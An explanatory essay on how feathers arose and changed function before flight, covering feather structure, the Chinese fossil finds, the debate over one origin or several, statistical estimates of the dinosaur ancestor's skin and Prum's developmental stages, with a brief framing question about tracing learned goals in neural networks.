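# How feathers changed function before flight, and what that implies for tracing the origins of learned goals

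## What is a feather, and why did people think it evolved for flight?

Feathers are outgrowths of the skin that today occur only on birds. Birds use them to fly, keep warm, shed water, hide and court. Hendrickx-Rodriguez and Lentink (2025) count at least 26 functions in modern birds in *The feather's multi-functional structure across nano to macro scales inspires hierarchical design*. For more than a century, most naturalists assumed that feathers, birds and flight had all begun together. Fossils found in China, beginning in 1996, overturned that assumption by showing feathers on dinosaurs that could not fly. Birds are a branch of the dinosaurs, and the usual account is that their ancestors used feathers first for warmth and signalling and only later for flight.

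A functional shift is a change over time in what a structure does for its bearer, whether the new role replaces the old one or joins it. For example, people used their fingers to grip food and tools long before pianos existed, and pianists still do. In Scientific American's *Dinosaur Feathers Came before Birds and Flight*, Richard Prum and Alan Brush, two biologists who study how feathers grow, compared the idea that feathers evolved for flight to the idea that fingers evolved for playing the piano. The comparison is not exact, since natural selection has reshaped wing feathers for flight but has not reshaped fingers for the piano. Biologists also dispute whether the feather is an exaptation, a trait that now helps its bearer in a role it did not originally evolve for.

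A fossil may preserve a feather's outline, its place on the body and sometimes its pigment bodies, but palaeontologists have to infer from these what the animal used the feather for. Which steps from warmth and signalling to flight do the fossils show, and which do people infer? The same question arises for a neural network, a program that acquires its behaviour as training adjusts a great many numerical settings. If such a network comes to pursue some outcome across many situations (a learned goal), can researchers trace that goal back to parts of the network that once did something else?

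### The parts of a feather

A typical feather has a central shaft, the rachis. Its hollow base, the calamus or quill, sits in a follicle, a pit in the skin that grows the feather and, after each moult, its replacement. Rows of branches, the barbs, run out from both sides of the rachis, and each barb branches into much finer barbules. Barbs that lie flat and hold together form a vane on each side of the shaft, and biologists call feathers with such vanes pennaceous.

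The vane is held together by hooklets on the barbules that point towards the feather's tip, which catch on the barbules of the next barb. Hendrickx-Rodriguez and Lentink describe the fastening as a slide with a lock, in which the hooklet runs along a raised edge on the neighbouring barbule until a small spine stops it. If the two are pulled apart, the bird refastens them by drawing the feather through its beak. In one set of tests, the force needed to separate them, about 44 millinewtons, hardly changed over 1,000 cycles of opening and repair. The barbules of flight feathers are spaced nearly the same in a hummingbird as in a condor, between 8 and 16 thousandths of a millimetre apart, probably because wider gaps would let air leak through the wing. Down feathers have no such hooklets. Their long barbules tangle into a loose tuft that traps air, so down insulates well but is useless as a wing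 surface.

Benton, Dhouailly and colleagues (2019), in *The early origin of feathers*, sort the feathers of living birds into seven types:

- bristles, which protect the eyes and face
- filoplumes, which have a sensory function
- down, mainly for insulation
- semiplumes, which have a rachis but a fluffy, open vane
- contour feathers, the closed and streamlined cover of the body
- tail feathers, for control in flight or for display
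- wing feathers, for powered flight

Fossils also preserve simpler feathers. The simplest is the monofilament, a single unbranched strand. More complex ones have tufts of filaments that share a base, or filaments that branch off a central one. These are followed by pennaceous feathers with two vanes of equal width, and then by those with vanes of unequal width.

Vane asymmetry, the ratio of the two vanes' widths, is important in arguments about flight. In a flying bird's outer wing feathers, the rachis lies close to the edge that meets the air first, so the front vane is narrow and the rear vane wide. This steadies the feather's angle in the airflow and keeps it from fluttering. Terrill and Shultz, in *On the multifunctionality of feathers and the evolution of birds*, note that the innermost flight feathers are almost symmetrical and that the ratio increases towards the wingtip, so a symmetrical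 fossil feather found alone does not prove that the animal was flightless.

Modern feathers are easy to define because they all grow from a follicle, consist of a particular family of proteins and branch in a particular way. Wild turkeys have a "beard" of breast bristles that contain the right proteins and branch, but biologists do not count them as feathers because they lack follicles. The earliest feathers are harder to define. Xu and Barrett (2025) point out in *The origin and early evolution of feathers* that these features probably evolved one after another, so the earliest feathers may have lacked some of them, and where to draw the line is partly a researcher's choice.

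### A simplified family tree

Each group in the table contains all those below it. The feather types follow Xu and Barrett.

| Group | Who belongs to it | Feathers at this level | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avemetatarsalia | Pterosaurs (flying reptiles) and all dinosaurs, including birds | Filaments in some pterosaurs; their status is in dispute | Origin 250 to 245 million years ago |
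| Dinosauria | Plant-eating ornithischians, long-necked sauropodomorphs, and theropods | Filaments in three known ornithischians; also in dispute | First convincing fossils in the Late Triassic, after about 237 million years ago |
| Tetanuran theropods | Most of the two-legged, mainly meat-eating dinosaurs | Monofilaments, then branched filaments in the subgroup Coelurosauria | Early Jurassic, about 200 to 175 million years ago |
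| Pennaraptora | Oviraptorosaurs, dromaeosaurs, troodontids, birds | Pennaceous feathers with symmetrical vanes | More than 160 million years ago |
| Paraves | Dromaeosaurs (*Velociraptor* and its kin), troodontids, birds | Asymmetrical vanes | At least 160 million years ago |
| Birds | *Archaeopteryx* and later birds | Full flight plumage | At least 150 million years ago |

The date for Paraves is based on *Anchiornis*, a small feathered member of the group that lived about 10 million years before *Archaeopteryx*, according to *dino feathers*, a news report on the proteins in fossil plumage. *Anchiornis* also gives a reason not to read the table as a strict sequence of steps. Its wing feathers had symmetrical vanes, although it belongs to the group in which Xu and Barrett place the origin of asymmetrical ones. Either its lineage lost the asymmetry or the trait arose a little later than the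 table shows.

### Homology and ancestral states

Two structures are homologous if both descend from one structure in a common ancestor. A bird's wing and a human arm are homologous as forelimbs despite their different uses, while a bird's wing and a fly's wing are not homologous even though both are used for flight. Because similar function is poor evidence of homology, biologists compare form, growth and chemistry. They use this evidence to propose that two structures are the same (primary homology), then check against the family tree whether a single origin explains which groups have the feature (secondary homology). For example, no known reptile scale branches as a feather does, so a branched filament on a fossil looks more like a feather than like a modified scale. Shared genes are harder to interpret. Benton and colleagues report that the same signalling pathways control the growth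 of shark denticles, reptile scales, hair and feathers. But structures that arose separately can still grow under the control of shared inherited pathways, which biologists call deep homology, so a shared pathway cannot by itself show that two skin coverings are the same organ.

Ancestral-state estimation uses statistics to infer an ancestor's traits from those of its descendants and a family tree. The oldest version, parsimony, picks the history with the fewest changes. The large flightless birds called ratites show how much the result depends on assumptions. Ostriches branched off first, and the tinamous, which fly, sit among the remaining ratites beside the extinct moa. A single loss of flight followed by a regain in tinamous takes two changes; if flight never returns once lost, the same tree needs at least three separate losses. Parsimony favours the regain, but biologists accept the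 repeated losses because flight is far easier to lose than to rebuild. Newer methods account for such differences by assigning a rate to each kind of change. If a lineage gains a trait at rate *a* and loses it at rate *b*, the chance that a lineage without the trait has it after time *t* is *a*/(*a* + *b*) × (1 − e^(−(*a* + *b*)*t*)). A computer applies this to every branch, sums over all possible states at the forks, and compares how probable the known animals' traits are with a feathered and an unfeathered ancestor. The estimates also depend on which animals are sampled. No fossil skin is known from several early branches near the root of the dinosaur tree, and Xu and Barrett expect that information from such early animals would have major effects on the estimates. Barrett told the Natural History Museum that feathered dinosaurs from the Triassic would suggest a feathered ancestor for all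 dinosaurs.

### Why feathers, birds and flight seemed to have one origin

The first known fossil feather was found in 1861 in the limestone quarries of Bavaria. *Evidence corroborates identity of isolated fossil feather as a wing covert* (2020) describes it as a modern-looking feather that seemed out of place in Jurassic rock. A skeleton surrounded by feather impressions was found the same year. This was *Archaeopteryx*, an animal between a pigeon and a crow in size, with the teeth and long bony tail of a reptile. Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* two years earlier. According to *The oldest Archaeopteryx* (2018), the fossil quickly became an argument for his theory and long remained the only good evidence for a transition from reptiles to birds.

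Naturalists classed *Archaeopteryx* as a bird chiefly because it had feathers. Among living animals only birds have them, so they seemed a reliable way to identify one. *Archaeopteryx* was the oldest feathered animal known, and its feathers were nearly the same as a modern bird's. With no simpler feathers to study, people reasoned backwards from the modern flight feather. In the classical theory, a reptile's scale grew longer, then frayed at the edges, then acquired hooks that closed the frayed edge into a vane. Flight seemed to explain the whole series of changes.

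Prum and Brush object that a feather is built differently from a scale. A feather begins as a tube, and the two faces of its vane come from the tube's outer and inner surfaces, whereas the two faces of a scale come from the top and bottom of a flat outgrowth. They add that only a closed, asymmetrical vane could have worked for flight, so flight cannot explain the simpler stages that came before that vane.

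The Victorians may well have been right that *Archaeopteryx* could fly. *Wing bone geometry reveals active flight in Archaeopteryx* (2018) reports that its wing bones have a combination of cross-sectional properties found only in flying birds, especially those that flap over short distances. Jingmai O'Connor, who led the study of a specimen now in Chicago, thinks it is the earliest known dinosaur that could fly with its feathers. In the Field Museum's *UV light and CT scans helped scientists unlock hidden details* (2025), O'Connor points to long feathers on the upper arm that closed the gap between wing and body. The mistake was to treat the oldest known feathered animal as the first that ever lived. In *Phylogenetic Context for the Origin of Feathers*, Sumida and Brochu (2000) criticised work that treated the origins of birds, feathers and flight as a single event without first showing that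 they were.

### Sinosauropteryx and Caudipteryx

In the 1970s the palaeontologist John Ostrom revived the theory that birds descend from theropods. If that was right, some theropods should have had feathers, but two decades later nobody had found one that did. Then a farmer in Liaoning Province, in north-eastern China, dug up a chicken-sized dinosaur with a fringe of fine strands from its head to the tip of its tail. Photographs of it reached a conference in New York in October 1996, and Ostrom wept when he saw them, according to Brusatte in *'He began to cry, and almost fell to the floor'*, an extract from a 2026 book. Chinese scientists named the animal *Sinosauropteryx* before the end of the year. It had ordinary short dinosaur arms and no wings. Because it was a fairly distant cousin of birds, Zimmer (1997) concluded that feathers might have been common among theropods.

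Philip Currie, the Canadian palaeontologist who brought the news, had spent less than an hour with the fossil. *An exceptionally well-preserved theropod dinosaur from the Yixian Formation of China* (Chen, Dong and Zhen, 1998) described two skeletons more fully and confirmed that the animal was a close relative of the small theropod *Compsognathus*. The identity of the strands remained in doubt. Critics thought they might be fibres of collagen, a structural protein inside the skin, that decay had frayed and exposed.

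*Caudipteryx*, described in 1998, overcame that objection. This turkey-sized animal had pennaceous feathers, with shafts and vanes, on its forelimbs and the tip of its tail, and these could not be mistaken for loose collagen. Its arms were too short for flight. Sceptics now argued that it was a bird that had lost the ability to fly. Scientific American's *Dinosaur Discovery Shows Feathers Came Before Flight* records the same objection to the Liaoning fossils in general. If the sceptics were right, *Caudipteryx* would reveal nothing about feathers before flight, just as an ostrich doesn't, because an ostrich inherited its feathers from ancestors that could fly. The evidence against their view came from the skeleton. Many analyses of the family tree place *Caudipteryx* with the oviraptorosaurs, outside the birds, and the anatomist Lawrence Witmer told Science News (1998) that the new animals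 looked like fairly conventional dinosaurs.

The Liaoning beds that held both animals are 128 to 124 million years old, more than 20 million years younger than *Archaeopteryx*, but the age of surviving specimens doesn't determine the order in which their lineages branched. The platypus is alive today, yet its lineage split from other mammals before they stopped laying eggs. Since *Caudipteryx* and birds both had pennaceous feathers, the simplest reading is that their common ancestor had them too, and that ancestor must have lived before *Archaeopteryx*. *Anchiornis*, a feathered animal older than *Archaeopteryx*, has since provided direct evidence.

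The fossils thus separated the origin of feathers from the origin of flight, but they did not show what the first feathers were for. In January 1997, when most specialists had seen only photographs of the fossils, Zimmer wrote that feathers had "presumably" served as insulation at first. The following year, Science News reported that some scientists speculated that down evolved for insulation and large plumes came later, for attracting mates. Prum and Brush doubt that anyone will ever know enough about the lineage in which feathers arose to choose between insulation, water repellency, courtship, camouflage and defence.

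## Which animals had feathers, and when did the first ones appear?

Palaeontologists largely agree on the order in which feather forms appeared among theropods, the mainly meat-eating dinosaurs from which birds descend. They disagree about when the first form arose and in which animal. Some think pterosaurs and dinosaurs inherited feathers from a common ancestor that lived about 245 million years ago. Others think feathers arose within the theropods about 175 to 200 million years ago, and that the filaments on pterosaurs and a few plant-eating dinosaurs are a different kind of structure.

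### The order among theropods

Xu and Barrett divide the theropod record into four stages, starting with monofilaments, which are single, unbranched strands. *Sciurumimus*, a megalosauroid from an early branch of the tetanurans, is the known feathered theropod furthest from birds on the family tree. It is known from a juvenile skeleton from the Late Jurassic of Germany, and its monofilaments form a crest along the tail. Monofilaments also occur in animals closer to birds, including the large tyrannosauroid *Yutyrannus* and the therizinosauroid *Beipiaosaurus*, but theirs are unusually broad. Xu and Barrett think the broad ones were probably specialised ornaments, which would make them a poor guide to the earliest strands.

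Branched filaments are the second stage. In *Sinosauropteryx*, several strands radiate from one base, while in *Dilong*, an early relative of the tyrannosaurs, they branch from both sides of a central strand. Feathers with two equal vanes follow at the base of Pennaraptora, and the oviraptorosaurs *Caudipteryx* and *Similicaudipteryx* both had them. Unequal vanes appear at the base of Paraves. The dromaeosaur *Microraptor* had them even on its feet, and *Mosaic evolution in an asymmetrically feathered troodontid dinosaur with transitional features* (Xu, Currie and colleagues, 2017) describes a troodontid that had them too. Since dromaeosaurs, troodontids and birds all include animals with unequal vanes, the simplest explanation is that their common ancestor had them, although the equal vanes of *Anchiornis* complicate this.

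This order comes from the family tree, not the ages of the rocks. *Sciurumimus*, with the simplest feathers, lived a few million years after *Anchiornis*, which already had vanes. The order is therefore only as reliable as each animal's place on the tree, and its lower end depends on very few animals. Barrett said in the Natural History Museum's *The first dinosaurs probably didn't have feathers* that animals like tyrannosaurs and compsognathids are the dinosaurs most distantly related to birds that all scientists agree had feathers. Both belong to Coelurosauria, a subgroup of the tetanurans. Without the single juvenile specimen of *Sciurumimus*, the undisputed record would start at Coelurosauria.

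The four stages also mark when each type of feather first appeared, and later types did not replace earlier ones. *Anchiornis* had radiating tufts, filaments with side branches and vaned feathers on the same body. Other forms disappeared without giving rise to any feathers in living birds. *Similicaudipteryx* had tail feathers that were ribbon-like near the base and had a vane only at the tip. Benton and colleagues compare them to display feathers in some early birds, but other researchers think they were ordinary feathers still emerging from their sheaths.

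Identifying a stage can be difficult because most of these fossils are flattened. Two crossed strands can look like a fork, and a dense mat of filaments can hide the branches within it. Feathers in amber keep their shape much better but are usually detached from the animal. Xu and Barrett count only one confirmed amber specimen with feathers from a theropod that was not a bird, and that theropod's place on the evolutionary tree is uncertain.

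### One origin or several

Under the early hypothesis, the filaments of pterosaurs, ornithischians and theropods are all feathers, and they go back to the base of Avemetatarsalia. Its supporters must explain why so many descendants lacked them. Skin impressions from duck-billed, horned and armoured dinosaurs show scales, often in many specimens. Nobody has found a filament on a long-necked sauropodomorph, and some pterosaurs seem to have been naked. Each of these groups would have had to lose its feathers, some of them separately.

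Benton and colleagues, who favour the early date, answer that feathers are easy to lose. The scales on a chicken's foot grow only where the embryo suppresses feathers, so a dinosaur could have become scaly by extending that suppression over more of its body. They suggest that giant dinosaurs no longer needed a covering, much as the African elephant has lost most of its hair, and that bony plates left the armoured groups little room for feathers. If so, the smaller, earlier and unarmoured members of these groups should have had filaments. Benton and colleagues recommend looking at these animals, but so far no fossil shows what their skin was like.

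Under the late hypothesis, true feathers evolved only in tetanuran theropods, beginning in the Early Jurassic. Scaly dinosaurs then need no special explanation, because their ancestors never had feathers to lose. But supporters of the hypothesis have to explain why pterosaurs, several ornithischians and theropods evolved filaments independently and at different times. They also need to show that true feathers differ from the other filaments in structure or growth, and they have not yet found a clear difference in the simplest strands.

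Deep homology, the reuse of inherited growth pathways by structures that arose separately, brings the two sides closer. Barrett allows that the common ancestor of pterosaurs and dinosaurs may have had the genetic means to grow filaments without having grown any. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Cellular structure of dinosaur scales reveals retention of reptile-type skin*, prefer a single origin but think that very similar genetic processes produced the filaments whether or not they arose only once. The two sides still disagree about whether the ancestor had filaments on its skin. This matters for function because an unused genetic pathway cannot insulate an animal or make it conspicuous.

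Some of the disagreement is about what "feather" means. Yang and colleagues find four meanings in the literature, from structures comparable to a modern bird's feathers to any filament or vane on any avemetatarsalian. The unbranched strands of *Sciurumimus* would not meet the criteria for a modern feather, but almost everyone treats them as early feathers because of the animal's position on the evolutionary tree.

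### Three ornithischians

Researchers have reported filaments in only three ornithischians. The first, *Tianyulong*, is a small heterodontosaurid from the Early Cretaceous of China with long bristles along its back and scales on its tail. The bristles are simple and resemble the monofilaments of theropods and pterosaurs in shape.

*Kulindadromeus*, from the Middle Jurassic of Siberia, had single strands around its head and chest and large scales on its shins and tail. Elsewhere it had small plates, each with five to seven filaments that trailed backwards. Xu and Barrett regard the plates as the least certain of the supposed feathers, since no theropod or pterosaur has anything like them. Dhouailly (2023), in *Evo Devo of the Vertebrates Integument*, estimates that the strands were about a tenth of a millimetre wide and 15 millimetres long. They do not appear to have been hollow, whereas a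 living feather grows as a tube. Dhouailly still accepts them as protofeathers, comparable to single barbs, but their apparent lack of a hollow centre could also mean that they were a different structure.

The third is *Psittacosaurus*, an early relative of the horned dinosaurs. Only one of hundreds of well-preserved specimens has filaments, a row of about 100 stiff bristles up to 16 centimetres long on top of the tail. Xu and Barrett suggest that filaments may have been common on small patches of otherwise scaly dinosaurs but rarely survived, or may have arisen independently in a few animals. If they were common, we can't be sure that any dinosaur known only from a few scraps of scaly skin lacked them.

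Under ultraviolet light, Yang and colleagues found that silica had replaced patches of a juvenile *Psittacosaurus*'s scaly skin, cell layer by cell layer. The skin's horny outer layer is 25 to 60 thousandths of a millimetre thick, against 5 to 10 in the unscaled skin of living birds, and is built like a crocodile's. They conclude that the animal kept reptile-type skin where it had scales and developed bird-type skin where it had bristles, but they sampled only the scaly parts. Xu and Barrett propose studying the skin around the bristles on the older specimen, which would support the early origin if it is bird-like and count against it if it is reptile-like.

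### Branches on pterosaurs

Reports of fluff on pterosaurs go back to 1831. Critics often dismissed early reports as accidents of preservation, but better fossils from Kazakhstan and China have convinced most specialists that many pterosaurs had a covering of fine strands. The palaeontologist Alexander Kellner named the strands pycnofibres to distinguish them from hair and feathers.

The case for calling them feathers became much stronger with Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Pterosaur integumentary structures with complex feather-like branching*. They studied two nearly complete anurognathids, a group of small pterosaurs, from Chinese rocks 165 to 160 million years old, and distinguished four kinds of filament:

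- single strands, 3.5 to 12.8 millimetres long, over most of the body
- bundles that form a brush at the end of a thicker strand, on the neck, forelimb, foot and tail
- straight strands with short side branches near the middle, around the head
- tufts that spread from a common base, on the wing membranes

The tufts look the same as the downy tufts of *Dilong* and other theropods. No known dinosaur had strands that branched only near the middle, though such strands resemble the facial bristles of living birds.

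David Unwin and David Martill argued in *No protofeathers on pterosaurs* (2020) that such branches may not be real. Overlapping single strands can look like a tuft, and a decaying fibre can fray into one. Pterosaur wings also contained stiffening fibres, called actinofibrils, which could fray in the same way. Critics in The Scientist's *Pterosaurs Sported Feathers, Claim Scientists* had raised the problem of fraying as soon as the 2018 paper appeared. One of them, Bennett, added that filaments for insulation or touch are common, from hairy spiders to furry moths, so they are weak evidence of a close relationship.

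The 2018 paper had already addressed part of this. If tufts were heaps of overlapping single strands, they should turn up wherever single strands do, yet they occur only on the wings. The side branches on the head filaments are less than 0.04 millimetres wide, while the single strands are more than 0.07, so overlap cannot have produced them. Benton, one of the paper's co-authors, told The Scientist that actinofibrils occur only in the wing membranes, whereas most of the filaments lie elsewhere on the body. That is a good answer for the brushes and the head filaments, but a weaker one for the tufts, which lie exactly where the actinofibrils were. An infrared spectrum of the strands fits the alpha-keratin of mammal hair better than the beta-keratin of feathers, although fossilisation may have altered the protein.

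Cincotta, Nicolaï and colleagues (2022), in *Pterosaur melanosomes support signalling functions for early feathers*, described a better specimen from Brazil, part of the skull of *Tupandactylus*, a crested pterosaur from the Early Cretaceous. Some of the structures near the back of the skull are single strands about 30 millimetres long. Others are 2 to 5 millimetres long and have a central shaft, with fine side branches along nearly its whole length, like the barbs on the rachis of a bird's feather. The branches splay apart where the shaft curves, which Cincotta and colleagues argue happens only if the shaft and branches are both stiff and the branches are attached all along the shaft.

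They answer each objection. Many of the branched structures lie alone on the rock, so overlap cannot explain them. The structures all have the same shape, whereas decay would have left random fragments. They also sit on a part of the skull that should have had no structural fibres, while the crest, which preserves such fibres, has no branched structures. The strands and the branched structures also contain pigment bodies of different shapes. These findings are the strongest evidence so far that some pterosaur filaments branched. Three years later, Xu and Barrett still asked for more documentation of branching in pterosaurs and ornithischians, and for evidence of follicles.

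Even if the branches are real, the structures may not be homologous with feathers. In Cincotta and colleagues' reconstruction, the common ancestor had single strands, brushes or tufts, and more complex forms then arose separately in pterosaurs and theropods. The featherlike shaft of *Tupandactylus* would therefore have evolved independently. If a shaft with barbs could arise twice, the resemblance between the two shafts is weak evidence that the simpler strands arose only once. Cincotta and colleagues think it unlikely that pterosaur filaments were a third kind of outgrowth, alongside hair and feathers, but do not completely rule it out.

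### Estimating the ancestor's skin

Both sides have used ancestral-state estimation to infer what covered the common ancestor, and have reached opposite results from nearly the same fossils. Barrett, Evans and Campione (2015), in *Evolution of dinosaur epidermal structures*, compiled a database of dinosaur skin traces, and most of their analyses gave dinosaurs a scaly ancestor. They noted that this result was sensitive to their assumptions about pterosaurs. Yang and colleagues (2018) objected that the analyses gave a scaly ancestor only when pterosaur filaments were coded as a different structure from dinosaur filaments, and they saw no anatomical basis for that coding. Barrett, Evans and Campione then repeated the analysis with 77 species, and Barrett told the Natural History Museum in 2020 that the ancestor stayed scaly even with feathered pterosaurs included in the tree.

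Yang and colleagues added four pterosaurs to the 2015 data, which covered 74 dinosaurs. They sorted the animals into six states: scales, monofilaments, brushes, tufts, open vanes and closed vanes. They then fitted models that differed in how freely one state could change into another and in how the tree's branches were dated. In their most likely model, the common ancestor had filaments, probably single strands. That model was also the most flexible, with a separate rate for each possible change, which meant 30 rates for 78 animals. Adding free rates to a model can't worsen its fit, so comparing models by likelihood alone favours the most flexible one. Yang and colleagues advise caution because other ways of rooting the tree gave a scaly ancestor or separate origins.

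Cincotta and colleagues added *Tupandactylus* and an "ordered" model, in which a lineage can move only one step at a time along the series from scales to closed vanes. To compare the models they used the corrected Akaike information criterion, or AICc, which penalises extra rates:

AICc = 2*k* − 2 ln *L* + 2*k*(*k* + 1)/(*n* − *k* − 1)

Here *L* is the likelihood, *k* is the number of rates and *n* is the number of animals. Lower scores are better. An ordered model with six states has ten rates, one up and one down for each of the five steps. With the published log-likelihood of −72.52 and 78 animals, the formula gives 145.04 + 20 + 3.28 = 168.32, matching the published score. A model's weight is e^(−Δ/2) divided by the sum of that quantity over all the models, where Δ is the gap between the model's score and the best one.

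The text of the paper gives the winning model a weight of 84% and concludes that the ancestor most probably had filaments, with roughly equal chances of single strands, tufts and brushes. The caption to the paper's family tree gives the weight as 64.56. A weight of 84% means that the model has 84% of the support shared among the models the team tried, not that there is an 84% probability that the ancestor had feathers. The weight does not reveal mistakes common to all the models, such as treating unlike structures as the same. Cincotta and colleagues accept that their result is compatible with separate origins, but favour a single origin as the simpler account.

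Two choices in the set-up favour a feathered ancestor. The analysis records only each animal's most complex covering, so one with scales over most of its body and bristles on its tail counts as having monofilaments. Yang and colleagues defend this as a minimal way to code incomplete fossils, but it removes much of the evidence for scales. The ordered model also penalises two lineages for going through the series separately, since each must pass through every step, and so it favours an ancestor that was already partway through.

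The lack of preserved skin near the root of the tree has the largest influence on the answer. Skin is missing for the first theropods and sauropodomorphs, and for the lagerpetids, silesaurids and aphanosaurs. Few land deposits from the Middle Triassic to the Early Jurassic could have preserved soft tissue, so the animals in the data lived long after the ancestor whose skin they are used to infer.

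Under the two-state formula from the previous section, the ancestor's state changes a descendant's chance of having feathers by e^(−(*a* + *b*)*t*), which shrinks as time passes. Suppose the first fossils with feathers are 70 million years younger than the ancestor. If the rates of gain and loss add up to 0.01 per million years, a feathered ancestor makes a feathered descendant 50 percentage points more likely than a scaly ancestor does. At 0.03, the difference is only 12 points. These rates are invented, but the real ones are also uncertain, and they are estimated from the same sparse fossils. Researchers could learn more about the ancestor from a single Triassic animal with preserved skin, on a short branch close to the root, than from many Cretaceous ones.

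Body size may distort the sample further. All the ornithischians and pterosaurs with known filaments were small, while many of the dinosaurs known to be scaly were large. Researchers don't yet know how much size affected feathering. David Evans, Barrett's co-author, said in the Royal Ontario Museum's *Origins of feathered dinosaurs more complex than first thought* that only new discoveries would resolve the question.

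### A crest without feathers

Spiekman, Foth and colleagues, in *Triassic diapsid shows early diversification of skin appendages in reptiles* (2025), described *Mirasaura*, a small reptile about 247 million years old with a tall crest of long, plume-like appendages along its back. Collectors found the first fossil in north-eastern France in the 1930s, but according to Nature Asia (2025) nobody recognised what it was until recent preparation connected the crest with a skeleton. *Mirasaura* was a drepanosauromorph, a member of an extinct Triassic group not closely related to dinosaurs or pterosaurs. Its appendages do not branch as feathers do, and Spiekman and colleagues conclude that they are not homologous to feathers or to any covering on a living animal.

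*Mirasaura* weakens one argument for an early origin of feathers. The pigment bodies in its appendages match the shape of those in feathers, but not those in reptile skin or mammal hair, even though the appendages are not feathers. Cincotta and colleagues had taken a similar match in *Tupandactylus* as further support for the view that pterosaur filaments are feathers. The *Mirasaura* crest is also direct evidence that elaborate skin outgrowths evolved more than once among reptiles, which makes the repeated gains under the late hypothesis less surprising.

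*Mirasaura* does not show that pterosaurs gained their filaments separately. In the Natural History Museum's *Bizarre new fossil reptile had crest unlike anything seen before*, Spiekman said that the genetic basis for complex skin appendages probably goes back more than 300 million years. If so, *Mirasaura*, pterosaurs and dinosaurs all inherited it, and their appendages could have had either separate origins or a single one.

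### What the date changes

Which animals offer evidence about the first role of feathers depends on which hypothesis is right. If feathers arose within the theropods in the Early Jurassic, the best evidence comes from early tetanurans and their nearest relatives. *Sciurumimus* lived later but would still be a fairly close guide. The filaments of pterosaurs and ornithischians would have evolved independently, so they could suggest what a coat of filaments is good for, but not what the ancestors of birds first used one for.

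If the older date is right, pterosaur filaments are direct evidence about the inherited covering, and *Sciurumimus* lived far too late to represent its beginning. University College Cork's *A new Triassic “wonder reptile” challenges ideas of skin and feather evolution* (2025) dates the oldest fossil feathers to about 70 million years after *Mirasaura*, and so almost 70 million years after the supposed ancestor. Researchers would then have to look for the first role of feathers in small Early and Middle Triassic animals, which are known from bones and footprints, with almost no preserved skin.

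## What does the growth of a living feather say about the order of its parts?

Hardly any skin survives from the animals that would show how feathers began, so biologists have also looked for clues in living birds. All feathers grow by the same series of steps, and some steps cannot happen until others have. In *Development and evolutionary origin of feathers* (1999), Prum used this dependence to propose what the earliest feathers looked like and the order in which they gained new parts. Palaeontologists described most known feathered dinosaurs later, so the fossils are a fair test of his proposal.

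### From a thick spot in the skin to a feather

Foth's *Introduction to the morphology, development, and ecology of feathers* describes feather growth from the embryo onwards. The skin thickens into rows of small patches called placodes. The embryo stops making placodes at a certain age, which limits how many feathers the bird can ever have. Each placode rises into a bud with a core of living pulp, which brings in blood and pigment cells. Growth begins at the tip of the bud, then moves to a ring of dividing cells at its base called the collar. Meanwhile, the base sinks into the skin and forms the follicle.

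A feather grows as a tube from a ring of dividing cells. New cells push older ones outwards, so the tip is the oldest part, as in a hair. The outer layer of the tube's wall hardens into a protective sheath. The layer beneath thickens into lengthwise ridges, one for each barb, and a single layer of cells on each side of a ridge becomes the barbules. The cells between the ridges then die and leave gaps. Hendrickx-Rodriguez and Lentink describe these temporary cells as passively carving out the branches. Finally, the remaining cells harden and die, and the barbs spread as they leave the sheath.

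If the ridges grow straight along the tube, they form a tuft of separate barbs, as in a chick's down. In a pennaceous feather, they spiral around the tube and fuse on one side to form the rachis, while new ridges start on the opposite side. When the sheath opens, the tube unrolls into a flat vane. Near the end of growth, ridges stop forming and the last stretch of tube stays whole as the quill. The same follicle may make a different type of feather after a moult.

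### Prum's five stages

Prum and Alan Brush describe the proposed stages in Scientific American:

1. **Tube.** A placode lengthens into a hollow, unbranched cylinder with a follicle at its base.
2. **Tuft of barbs.** The collar separates into a sheath and a layer of barb ridges. The ridges are divisions of the tube's wall, so they need the tube.
3. **Shaft and barbules, in either order.** Spiral growth fuses ridges into a rachis, and the barbs grow barbules. Both changes need barb ridges. Together they produce a feather with a loose, open vane.
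4. **Closed vane.** The barbules on one side of each barb grow hooklets. These need barbules on the next barb to catch on.
5. **Specialised vanes.** These include the unequal vanes of a flight feather.

Prum bases the order on what each part is made from, since a tube's wall has to exist before it can divide into ridges. This differs from the old idea that an embryo replays the adult forms of its ancestors. The plain, tubular quill forms last in a growing feather, yet Prum puts a plain tube first in evolution.

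Later parts depend strongly on earlier ones in the steps from tube to ridges and from ridges to rachis. The rachis and barbules can each form without the other, so Prum and Brush leave their order open. The dependence is weakest in the step from closed to unequal vanes. Foth traces the narrow outer vane to differences in the length and angle of the barbs, which a feather without hooklets could also have. Closed and unequal vanes are linked more by flight, because air would leak through an open vane whatever its proportions.

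*A New Helical Crossed-Fibre Structure of β-Keratin in Flight Feathers* summarises the classical theory, in which the shaft evolved first, then barbs and then barbules. But the rachis of a living feather consists of fused barb ridges, so it could not have come before them. The classical order works only if the first shaft formed differently, and the growth of living feathers gives no reason to expect that.

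### The signals that control growth

Cells in a growing feather influence their neighbours by releasing signalling molecules. Matthew Harris, John Fallon and Prum studied two of these molecules. Sonic hedgehog (Shh) makes cells divide, and Bmp2 limits that division and encourages cells to specialise. Prum and Brush report that both appear first in the placode, then at the tip of the young tube, and then in lengthwise stripes between the forming barb ridges. The stripes cannot form until there is a tube for them to run along. In pennaceous feathers, later changes to the stripes set up the spiral growth that makes the rachis.

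Xu and Barrett list the signals that researchers have linked to each feature:

| Feature | Signals |
|---|---|
| Feather type, and where feathers grow | Wnt/β-catenin, FGF, BMP |
| Barbs and rachis | BMP, noggin, Shh |
| Position of the rachis | Wnt3a |
| Vane | Wnt2b |
| Unequal vanes | Retinoic acid |

According to Benton and colleagues, BMP and noggin, a protein that blocks BMP, control the formation of barb ridges, and a high ratio of BMP to noggin makes the ridges fuse into a rachis. They also report that retinoic acid, which the body makes from vitamin A, alters the angle between barbs and rachis. Foth traces unequal vanes to two differences, one of which is in this angle.

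Prum and Brush took the results for Shh and Bmp2 as confirmation of the first three stages of their model. The results show that a living feather builds each pattern on the one before. But both the results and the model come from living birds, so the results can't show that any adult animal wore a feather that stopped at an earlier pattern.

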